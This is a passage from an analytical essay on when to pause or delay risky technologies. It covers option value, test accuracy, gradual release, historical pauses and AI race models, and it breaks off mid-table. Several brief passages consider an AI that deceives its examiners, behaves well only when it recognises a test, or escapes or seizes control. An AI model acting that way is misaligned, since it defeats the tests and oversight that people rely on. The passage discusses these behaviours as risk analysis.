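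Whether knowledge carries over to stronger AI is just as important. Gan doesn't measure this either, but compares keeping all of the early knowledge with losing half of it. In the earlier table of pauses, losing half reduces the benefit of an immediate pause from 60 points to 44, a much bigger difference than any choice of starting month made there. Learn-then-replay also no longer achieves both of its promised results at the assumed productivity. Some loss is plausible, because a test that catches a fault in an AI too weak to deceive its examiners may miss the same fault in a stronger one, much as a gene drive that behaves well in a cage may behave differently in a wild population.

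Researchers could study carry-over without waiting for a pause, by taking safety methods that work on one generation of AI, applying them unchanged to the next, and comparing how often each generation misbehaves. Misbehaviour rates in tests don't measure the hazard of catastrophe, so this would not supply Gan's missing number. But the case for an early pause would be stronger if the methods kept working for several generations, and weaker if they regularly stopped working after one.

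## Waiting in order to learn

A delay can be worthwhile even if nobody makes the technology safer, because people may find out how dangerous it already is. Suppose biologists have finished a gene drive and have no way to improve it. Another year of watching caged mosquitoes might show that the drive can spread to other species, and then nobody would release it. Binder's rule doesn't count the value of discoveries like this.

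### Option value

Take a technology that has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being dangerous. Launching it is worth 100 if it is safe and −300 if it is dangerous, and never launching is worth nothing. With these invented figures, launching now is worth on average

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60.

That is clearly better than never launching. But suppose a year's delay would lose a tenth of the value and reveal for certain whether the technology is safe. People would then launch only if it was, and waiting would be worth

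0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81.

If the year revealed nothing, people would face the same gamble with a tenth of its value gone. Waiting would then be worth 54, so they should launch now. The chance to learn raises the value of waiting from 54 to 81, and that difference of 27 is the option value. An irreversible step therefore has to be better than waiting, not just better than doing nothing.

Economists worked this out in the 1970s while thinking about nature conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even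 if they don't mind risk. In the example above, a planner who does this treats the technology as worth 60 and sees no reason to wait, because 60 next year is worth only 54 today.

Perfect information is worth waiting for when the expected harm it avoids exceeds the expected benefit lost by the delay. Here the harm avoided is 0.1 × 300 = 30, and the benefit lost is a tenth of 90, or 9. It would be worth losing up to a third of the technology's value to get this information.

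The forest is a slightly misleading precedent, though. Leaving it standing for another year keeps both options open, but postponing a medical technology is irreversible for patients who die in the meantime. Someone who would lose half the value by waiting a year should prefer the launch, because even perfect information makes waiting worth only 45 to them. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it also fails when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time.

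### How good the test has to be

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the year's delay pays for a single test that gives the right answer with probability q, whether the technology is safe or dangerous. If people launch after a pass and give up after a fail, waiting is worth

0.9 × [0.9 × q × 100 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 300] = 108q − 27.

This is more than 60 only if q is above about 81%.

| How often the test is right | Value of waiting | Best decision |
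|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81 | Wait |
| 90% | 70 | Wait |
| 81% | 60 | Nearly a tie |
| 75% or less | 54 | Launch now |

At 75% or below, the test result shouldn't change anyone's decision, because launching would still be at least a fair gamble after a fail. Between 75% and 81%, the result is useful but doesn't justify waiting a year.

Whether a test is worth waiting for depends as much on the kind of mistakes it makes as on how many. A test that never rejects a safe technology is worth the wait even if it catches only 22% of dangerous ones, but one that catches every dangerous technology is not worth the wait if it rejects more than 26% of safe ones. False alarms do a lot of harm here because the technology is probably safe.

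Waiting is easier to justify when the expected gains and losses from launching now nearly balance. If a dangerous launch were worth −800 instead of −300, launching now would be worth only 10 on average, so postponing it would lose very little. A test without false alarms would then justify the delay even if it caught just 1.4% of dangerous technologies.

Suppose the test is right 90% of the time and a second test's errors would be independent of the first's. The best plan is then to launch after a pass and test again after a fail. A pass lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 1.2%, so another year of testing would lose more than it could save. After a fail, the chance rises to 50%, and launching would be worth −100. Giving up would be worth 0, and a second test would be worth 27.

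### Bostrom's safety tests

Bostrom's multiphase model includes a plan of this kind. When a superintelligent system first becomes ready, its launch risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99%, and people consider all seven values equally likely. Safety work then lowers the true risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. Each time this work removes another fifth of the remaining risk, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current launch risk.

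By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A system that started at 99% risk is now at 79% and has only a 21% chance of passing, while one that started at 1% almost always passes. A pass therefore makes the lower risk levels more likely. The next table uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, to calculate the size of the change from Bostrom's figures.

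| Evidence so far | Estimated launch risk at the first test (about 2 months) | At the second test (about 7 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work alone, no tests | 40% | 32% |
| Passed every test | 24% | 13% |
| Failed every test | 64% | 56% |

After seven months of the same safety work, the estimated risk can be 13% or 56%, depending on the test results. No single launch date suits both cases, so Bostrom calculates a policy for when to launch or keep working, based on the date and the results so far. Under this policy, people launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. Unless the system was very risky to begin with, they usually launch within a year or two. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing sometimes shortens the average wait and sometimes lowers the average risk at launch.

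The gain in expected value looks small, which Bostrom attributes to the tests being few and crude. They can distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but they can't reliably distinguish a system with a 10% risk from one with a 20% risk. He adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. If a company would launch even after a failed test, testing only delays the launch.

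The table probably makes repeated passes look too reassuring. It treats the tests as independent, so a dangerous system that passed once by luck is likely to fail the next time. But the tests may all miss the same danger, in which case a second pass adds little to the first. A system that could recognise a test and behave well during it would pass every time, however dangerous it was.

### Slow adoption while society learns

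The same reasoning applies to a technology that spreads gradually through an economy. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine a new technology that any sector can adopt and that improves faster than the old one. It may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some of the sectors that have adopted it would then be unable to go back to the old one.

In their example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, so each quiet year makes it less likely that one is coming. The chance falls to 8% after 20 quiet years and to 3% after 40. If disaster strikes, half the sectors using the technology at the time cannot stop using it, and the damage in each is one to five times what the sector produces.

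A planner who cares about everyone should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, starting with the sectors where it could do the least harm. Under the paper's formula, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it improves 1.8 points faster.

| Growth advantage of the new technology | First sectors adopt | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
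|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 1.8 points a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. First, they assume that damage is proportional to the technology's capability, so a technology that improves faster also becomes more dangerous faster. Second, when a technology keeps improving quickly, more of its benefits lie in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of the total. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

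The advice to go slowly also depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification on the grounds that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They accept that early adoption might teach people more, and leave the study of experiments in a few sectors to later work.

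### Dangers that appear only in use

Some dangers are very hard to find in a laboratory. Business & Finance gives the example of the inventor Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon. Both were extremely useful, but leaded petrol caused lead poisoning and Freon released gases that damaged the ozone layer. Governments eventually banned them.

If people can learn about a danger only by using the technology, waiting teaches them nothing. Gans (2024) builds a model on this idea in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a response to Acemoglu and Lensman. In the first of the model's two periods, people choose what share of the economy will adopt AI. If AI is harmful, the chance that they notice by the end of the period equals that share, so full adoption would show for certain whether AI is harmful.

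The worked example fits this model if AI yields 100 a period when it is safe and loses 300 when it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If people could learn nothing, they should adopt AI only when the chance of harm is below 25%. The next table shows what they should do in the first period if they can learn by using AI. "Irreversible" means they can never reduce the share they have adopted.

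| Chance that AI is harmful | Best adoption if reversible | Best adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All |
| 20% | All | 69% |
| 27% | All | 44% |
| 35% | All | None |
| 45% | None | None |

(These figures come from the model's payoffs, because some of the formulas printed in the 2024 manuscript contain slips.)

When people can reverse their decision, they should adopt AI fully even at a 35% chance of harm. On average they lose 40 in the first period, but they find out whether to continue. When they cannot reverse it, an optimist should hold back somewhat. At a 20% chance of harm, for instance, the best share of AI to adopt falls from 100% to 69%. A mild pessimist, who would otherwise adopt none, should adopt some in order to learn.

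*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in *Economic Policy*, summarises the argument as turning precaution "on its head". The argument is persuasive for the harms Gans mostly has in mind, such as misinformation and disruption to schools. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change how millions of people behave. Laboratory testing works better for drugs, buildings and other products that behave much the same outside the laboratory as inside it.

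The argument is much weaker for a catastrophe. In Gans's model, a failure in the first period harms people only in proportion to how much they have adopted the technology, and everyone survives into the second period to use what they have learned. A failed launch by definition leaves people no second period, so they could not use what they learned from it.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

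People can probably learn about the dangers of most technologies both by using them and by waiting, and some side effects appear only after a technology has been in use for some time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo consider a firm that decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Both scaling up and the passage of time reveal something about the danger. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. It also knows at least as much as the regulator.

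The regulator does not know what the firm has learned or exactly what the firm wants, but the best policy is still fairly simple. At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The cap moves as new evidence arrives. The firm may go as fast as it likes below the cap and pays no tax.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst case than the adaptive cap. A firm that stays below the cap despite its appetite for risk must see some value in holding back, perhaps because it expects bad news. Society is more cautious, so it benefits from that restraint at least as much. The adaptive cap is also the only policy with the best worst case that a regulator would never later want to replace with a plainly better one. This matters because a firm that expects the regulator to change course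 can plan around the change. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier model, in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), led to a hard quota on research with a fixed tax below it.

The result depends on the firm being more willing than society to take risks. If the firm were more cautious than society, its slowness could waste a good technology. The guarantee is also limited by the regulator's information, because in the worst case society does no better than if the regulator were in direct control. A regulator who badly misjudged the danger would set a bad cap. The paper leaves open where the limits should be and how anyone would enforce them.

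Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI now looks premature, because stronger AI has not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building it. The first reason is weaker than the second. Most gambles with a 10% chance of disaster turn out well, so a good outcome is weak evidence that the gamble was wise.

### Gradual release

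A speed limit is one way to release a technology gradually. Another is what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors where the technology could do little damage may use it freely, while those where it could do a lot have to wait until it seems reasonably safe. Either way, people learn from its use while relatively few are exposed to its risks.

The gain can be large. Return to the technology worth 100 if safe and −300 if dangerous, and suppose that only use reveals which it is. People release it to a tenth of users for a year, then to everyone else if nothing goes wrong. If it is safe, the first group gets 10 at once and the others get 81 after the delay. If it is dangerous, the harm stops at 30. The plan is worth

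0.9 × 91 − 0.1 × 30 = 78.9,

which is nearly as good as the 81 from a perfect laboratory test and much better than the 60 from launching to everyone at once.

This calculation assumes that the danger appears within the year. If 0.1% of users get the technology first and their number doubles every year, it reaches everyone in about ten years. A harm that takes ten years to appear would then show up only after everyone was exposed. Each step therefore has to last long enough for the feared harms to appear. A small trial can also miss dangers that arise only at scale, such as the effect of a new algorithm on an election.

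Gradual release fails completely when the first serious failure is the irreversible one. Suppose that releasing the dangerous version to even a tenth of users causes the full loss of 300. The plan is then worth

0.9 × 91 − 0.1 × 300 = 51.9,

which is worse than launching to everyone at once. People would run the whole risk during the trial and postpone most of the benefit. If a dangerous version might cause either the full loss or only the limited one, a gradual release beats an immediate full launch as long as the chance of the full loss is below 70%.

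A small trial could easily fail to contain a gene drive, because the drive is designed to spread from even a few hundred released mosquitoes to the rest of the population. Similarly, an AI able to seize control might do so as easily in a trial with a thousand users as in one with a billion.

For AI, people can instead raise the system's capability step by step, as Bostrom expects researchers to do once a system is ready. This helps if weaker versions fail in the same ways as stronger ones and people can still recover from those failures. But if the danger appears only once the system is strong enough to escape control, the earlier steps will all look safe. People could then infer very little from them about the next step, and would have to rely on what they could learn without taking it.

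## What past delays achieved and cost

People have delayed technologies they feared several times, so the argument for delay can draw on history as well as models. Four well-documented cases come from genetic engineering, virus research, medicine and road transport. For each, we ask whether the delay lowered the risk, what people lost by waiting, whether the delay ended when they intended, and what we can't conclude from the case.

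### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might turn a harmless microbe into one that resisted antibiotics, made a dangerous toxin or caused cancer. In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments until a conference could assess the danger. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that the letter dismayed many scientists but that everyone observed the moratorium.

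The conference met seven months later at Asilomar in California. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and allowed others only in secure laboratories, using weakened organisms that would struggle to survive outside. Regulators relaxed these rules as evidence accumulated. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and pupils at good high schools were doing some of them.

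The moratorium ended about as well as a delay can. The organisers tied it to a meeting that had a definite question to answer, and the rules that replaced it could be loosened step by step. It also seems to have done little harm, since it held up a limited set of experiments for seven months. The years under strict guidelines probably did more harm, but Berg and Singer give no estimate. Useful products arrived later than the scientists at Asilomar had predicted, but Berg and Singer attribute this to technical difficulties. They complain more about restrictions that stayed in place after the reasons for them had gone. In 1995, plants with precise, known genetic changes still faced stricter rules than plants from ordinary breeding programmes, which probably contain unknown changes.

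The moratorium is much harder to credit with lowering the risk, because there was probably very little risk to lower. Berg and Singer report that scientists had done millions of experiments in 20 years without any documented hazard to public health. But by themselves, a million uneventful experiments show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of disaster is below about three in a million per experiment, which could still mean three disasters in the next million. The discovery that genes also move between species in nature is probably better evidence of low risk, because it means the experiments were less novel than people had feared.

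The moratorium gave people time to agree on precautions, but it did little to reveal that the danger was small. The participants at Asilomar had few data, and most of the reassuring evidence came from cautious experiments after the moratorium ended. Pausing may still have been the right decision in 1974, when nobody knew how dangerous the technique was and waiting had option value. But the case can't show that a delay makes a truly dangerous technology safer. Berg and Singer are also judging a process they organised themselves, in a small research community with no commercial products to protect.

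### Gain-of-function research

The most controversial gain-of-function experiments make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Two groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. A broader pause followed in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, one of which may have exposed as many as 75 government scientists to anthrax. CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research* reported that the US government stopped funding new experiments that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or help them spread among mammals through respiratory droplets.

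The pause had no set end date and was to last until the government had weighed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy, which took 38 months. NIH ended it on 19 December 2017 with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Under the new policy, an independent panel of experts assesses a proposal's safety, benefits and ethics before the health department considers it, according to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017). CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported at the time that some experts thought the policy left important questions open, such as how researchers should publish dangerous findings.

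Officials have rarely used the new review. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, lists only four projects on its page *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*. Two of them had passed scientific review in 2013, and their researchers spent their funding on other work during the pause. The funding agency did not refer either project for the new review until 2018, after the pause had formally ended.

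While the pause lasted, the experiments it stopped could not cause an accident. How much that was worth depends on how likely they were to start a pandemic, which nobody knows. Suppose each of the two projects had a one in 10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic that killed ten million people. Pausing both for three years would then save 6,000 lives on average. If the chance were one in ten million, the same pause would save six. The lost benefits are just as uncertain, because supporters of the research expect it to help people prepare for natural pandemics, and nobody can say what the missing experiments would have found. The pause also applied only to American federal funding, so researchers with other sources of money could continue.

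Less than eight years after the first pause ended, the government was again holding up experiments while it decided which ones to allow. In May 2024 the White House had issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had revised or replaced the policy. The order gave them 120 days, but that deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

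### Drug approval

Medicine has much better data on the downsides of delay, because regulators hold back every new drug until its maker has tested it. Since 1938, American companies have had to show that new drugs are safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required evidence that a drug works. Companies then had to run longer trials before selling a new drug.

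Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure whether the 1962 law did more good than harm. The number of new drugs with a previously unsold active ingredient fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70, and Peltzman attributed much of the fall to the law. He used demand for new drugs and experts' judgements of their quality to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients, and compared this with the money patients no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work. He found that the lost benefits were far larger, and that the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10% on all drug purchases.

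Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Peltzman in a sympathetic libertarian magazine, puts the net cost of preventable sickness and death at $300–400 million a year. According to the same profile, the law did not reduce the proportion of new drugs that were ineffective.

The study's main weakness is that it compares the years before the law with the years after it. Thalidomide would have made doctors and companies more careful under any law, and easy discoveries may have been running out. Fewer new drugs appeared in Britain too, although the fall was steeper in the United States, so the law was probably one cause among several. The study also covers only eight years under the new rules. If stricter testing prevents one disaster on the scale of thalidomide every few decades, the benefit could easily not show up in eight years of data.

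Even if Peltzman was right on average, the best amount of testing varies by disease, because waiting does much more harm when people are dying quickly. *Peltzman Revisited*, which applies a similar analysis to recent policy, finds that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculate how much evidence the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should require to approve drugs for each disease. A regulator can mistakenly approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. Requiring stronger evidence makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Isakov and colleagues instead look for the standard that minimises the combined expected harm from both mistakes, using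 data on how much death and disability each disease causes.

Suppose, to simplify, that half of all drugs tested work and that the trial is large enough to detect 90% of those at the usual standard of evidence. The best standard then depends on how bad it is to reject a good drug compared with approving a useless one, which is why the answer varies so much.

| Harm of rejecting a good drug, relative to approving a useless one | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Resulting chance of rejecting a good drug |
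|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1.0% | 18% |
| A third | 2.5% | 10% |
| Equal | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Ten times | 18% | 1.0% |

In this example, the usual standard is right only if approving a useless drug is three times as bad as rejecting a good one. That might be true for a mild condition with decent treatments, but it is very unlikely for a disease that kills most patients within a year. An earlier working paper with the same title, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, puts the best standard for pancreatic cancer at 27.9%, about eleven times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best standard is below 2.5%, so the FDA is slightly too lenient. Binder's model similarly implies that people who face more danger while they wait should accept more risk when they stop.

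If the FDA accepted weaker evidence, companies would have more reason to test drugs that probably don't work, which could undermine the conditions that justified the lenient rule. In the simplified example, if one drug in ten works instead of one in two, the best standard for equal harms tightens from 5.3% to 1.1%. The FDA has moved only part of the way towards this approach. In its draft guidance on trials that take earlier evidence into account, the first proposed way of judging success still ties the trial to the ordinary error rate. A statistics blog post, *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), remarks that this does not sound encouraging.

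Unlike the moratorium and the funding pause, the testing requirement is permanent, but each drug's wait ends when its maker has enough evidence. This works because a regulator that judges thousands of drugs can withdraw bad ones and learn from its mistakes.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars raise the same question. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so waiting for safer driverless cars means more deaths caused by human drivers. In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND simulated 500 possible futures to see whether waiting could save lives overall. Two of these futures appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

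| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| American lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in this comparison, even though people adopt the late cars faster. The early cars improve with experience on the road and are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Across the 500 futures, early release saved more lives in the short run in most cases and in the long run in all of them. At best, waiting led to about as many deaths as early release. That happened only if cars could improve rapidly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

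The record of Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, suggests that it was more plausible than they thought. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Americans drive roughly that far every 45 minutes, based on the national total in Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues' *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. Yet Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. If a few thousand cars can become this safe, a country could wait for much safer cars and get them before 2040. But Waymo improved its cars by releasing them in a few cities and expanding from there, a middle course between RAND's two scenarios.

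Waymo's figures come from the company itself, but independent research supports them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. There is less evidence about deaths. At the national average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would have led to only about three deaths over the distance Waymo covered, so even a large difference would be hard to detect.

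Counting lives also leaves out who is saved and who is killed. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes hypothetical robotaxis that save 30,000 lives but kill 10,000 schoolchildren by breaking traffic laws. Fewer people would die overall, but the public would probably reject the robotaxis, and with good reason. Waymo's results so far don't show this pattern, since its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists.

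Public anger can also turn an early release into a long delay. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could stop the whole industry and lead to more deaths than anything else, so the right time for release is probably when the cars are between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect. Kalra's husband ran a driverless car company when the study came out, but this advice is more cautious than the study's numbers would suggest. The journalist Andrew Hawkins makes a similar point in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), noting that Uber's driverless car programme and General Motors' Cruise both closed after people were hurt.

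### Two pauses on the freeway

Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, where its cars had problems in 2026. Waymo describes the first incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the national road safety regulator. In April its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May seven cars drove between traffic cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. The company restricted freeway driving the next day, changed the software and began to return to freeways 37 days later, on 25 June.

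Despite the changes, three cars entered another construction zone near San Francisco on 5 November, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the November construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

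The first pause ended quickly, and Waymo decided when its cars were ready. The California ban has no end date. It will last until Waymo shows the state that its cars can recognise and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This test is stricter because someone outside the company has to accept the result. By late November, Waymo had sent its fleet another software update.

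Nobody knows yet whether these pauses saved lives. The first pause may have made the cars safer, though still not safe enough, but judging that would require knowing how many freeway miles they drove before and after the update. During the pauses, passengers took slower streets or rode with human drivers, who may or may not be safer on a freeway than Waymo's software.

### Failures that people could correct

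People who end a delay too early can usually correct the mistake. When Waymo's first fix failed, California could take the cars off the freeway again. Engineers likewise improved airbags after they were in use. Airbags had killed about 320 people in the United States by 2009, partly because early designs were dangerous for some passengers. But Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, cite an estimate that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 American lives by 2017. Keeping them out of cars until they were perfect would have been a serious mistake.

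RAND's and Peltzman's results don't apply directly to a launch that could end in irreversible catastrophe, mainly because both studies add up many separate successes and failures. In RAND's study, early release does so well partly because each crash helps prevent later ones, but the lesson of a catastrophic launch would come too late. Likewise, a 28% chance of approving a useless cancer drug may be acceptable when doctors can stop prescribing it, but the same chance would be much harder to accept if the mistake were permanent and affected everyone.

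Gain-of-function research is the closest of the four cases to an irreversible launch, because nobody could take back an engineered virus that had spread around the world. It also has the weakest evidence, because people know how long the pause lasted and which projects it held up, but not how likely those projects were to cause a pandemic. The four cases are therefore much more useful for estimating what is lost by delaying and how a delay might end than for judging how much catastrophic risk it removes.

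None of these technologies has caused an irreversible catastrophe, but that is not very reassuring either. If a past launch had killed everyone, nobody would be here to study it, so people can only study launches that humanity survived. Even without that problem, four cases are far too few to show that the risk was low. If each had carried a 5% risk of irreversible catastrophe, there would still have been about an 81% chance of all four avoiding one. It would take 59 launches in a row without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk of each was below 5%.

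## Delay when rivals and governments affect the pace

In most of those cases, someone could ensure that the delay was observed. A small community of biologists kept to the 1974 moratorium, and California could immediately take one company's cars off its freeways. AI is harder to delay because several companies and at least two countries are developing it, and each fears that another will succeed first.

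The models in earlier sections assume that a single decision-maker sets the launch date. Bostrom admits that nobody has that much control. The ideal date may be out of reach, or the only ways to reach it could make the timing much worse. So even if the first three premises hold, the fourth may fail because people may be unable to carry out the delay, use it well or end it.

### Why a single actor takes too much risk

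Under Binder's rule, a government that faces a 1% chance of destruction each year, say from nuclear war, would launch the technology when the risk is about 9%, while humanity as a whole should wait until it is about 1%. In the worked example, launching that early would raise humanity's chance of failure from under 5% to about 10%. Even a careful, well-informed government could choose to do this, because launching lets it escape a danger of its own while the whole world shares the risk of the launch.

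Sharing a safety technique can raise the total risk by prompting a threatened government to launch sooner. Suppose the launch risk is 17% and the government plans to wait another six years. Researchers then publish a technique that halves the risk to 8.5%, and the government launches at once. Had it waited, and had international tension eased during those six years, it might have become as patient as everyone else and held off until the launch risk fell below 1%. Humanity's total risk, including the background hazard, would then have been about 3.6%, less than half of the 8.5% it faces with the technique published.

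This argument works only if something would have changed during the wait. A government that stayed under threat would have launched six years later anyway, at 8.7% risk, so publishing the technique would have done slightly more good than harm. So developers have a reason to consider who will use a safety technique, but only a fairly weak reason to keep it secret.

Actors also misjudge safety, and the most optimistic one launches first. Suppose ten projects could launch, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its system is safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one project makes this mistake.

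### Racing against a rival

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the set-up. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the chance that its launch avoids disaster. A disaster is equally bad for every team.

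The teams also feel *enmity*, which is how much they mind a rival winning. At an enmity of 0, a team considers a rival's safe victory as good as its own, and at 1 it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows how capable the teams are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. Winning is then worth almost s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The second team will accept defeat as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses exactly that much safety, and the risk of disaster is

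1 − Δ/e,

or zero if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

| Leader's advantage | Risk if enmity is 1 | Risk if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, because the runner-up is usually closer behind. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and enmity is total, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Teams can lower the risk by making it less bad to lose, which is the aim of a windfall clause, a company's advance promise to share any enormous profits it makes from AI.

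Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, so the technology arrives sooner and is more dangerous. This makes sense because a firm's own safety work matters only if that firm comes first, which is less likely when it has more rivals.

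They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Suppose, using invented figures, that a launch has a 30% chance of a disaster that costs every firm 300, and otherwise gives the winner 100. A firm with no rivals would expect to lose 20 by launching (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300), so it would not launch. But if a rival is certain to launch, staying out means an expected loss of 90, and joining the race with an even chance of winning cuts that loss to 55. Each firm may therefore race because it expects the other to, although both would be better off if neither did.

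*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this kind of situation the "suicide region". Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor can help, but only under some conditions.

Two rivals can sometimes hold back without a regulator. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while safety improves at a fixed, slower rate. Once either firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster could happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. When the firms are level with each other, both pause if they are slightly ahead of safety but race if they are far ahead. This is probably because a late pause has to last much longer before safety catches up, while each further advance adds less danger than the one before.

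Rivals may find it hardest to stop just when Bostrom thinks a pause would help most, which is a problem for his advice to move quickly and pause late. Inspections may not solve it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, checking each other's research slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable. According to the summary of Fudenberg and Koh in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities also make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. Rivals who want a late pause would probably have to agree well in advance on the pause and how to check it.

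### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom compares a pause by the leading developer, a national moratorium and an international ban. The lengths given below for the moratorium and the ban come from the AI Futures Project.

| Kind of pause | Likely length | What ends it | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader uses up its lead | A few months | A rival catches up | The rival may be less careful |
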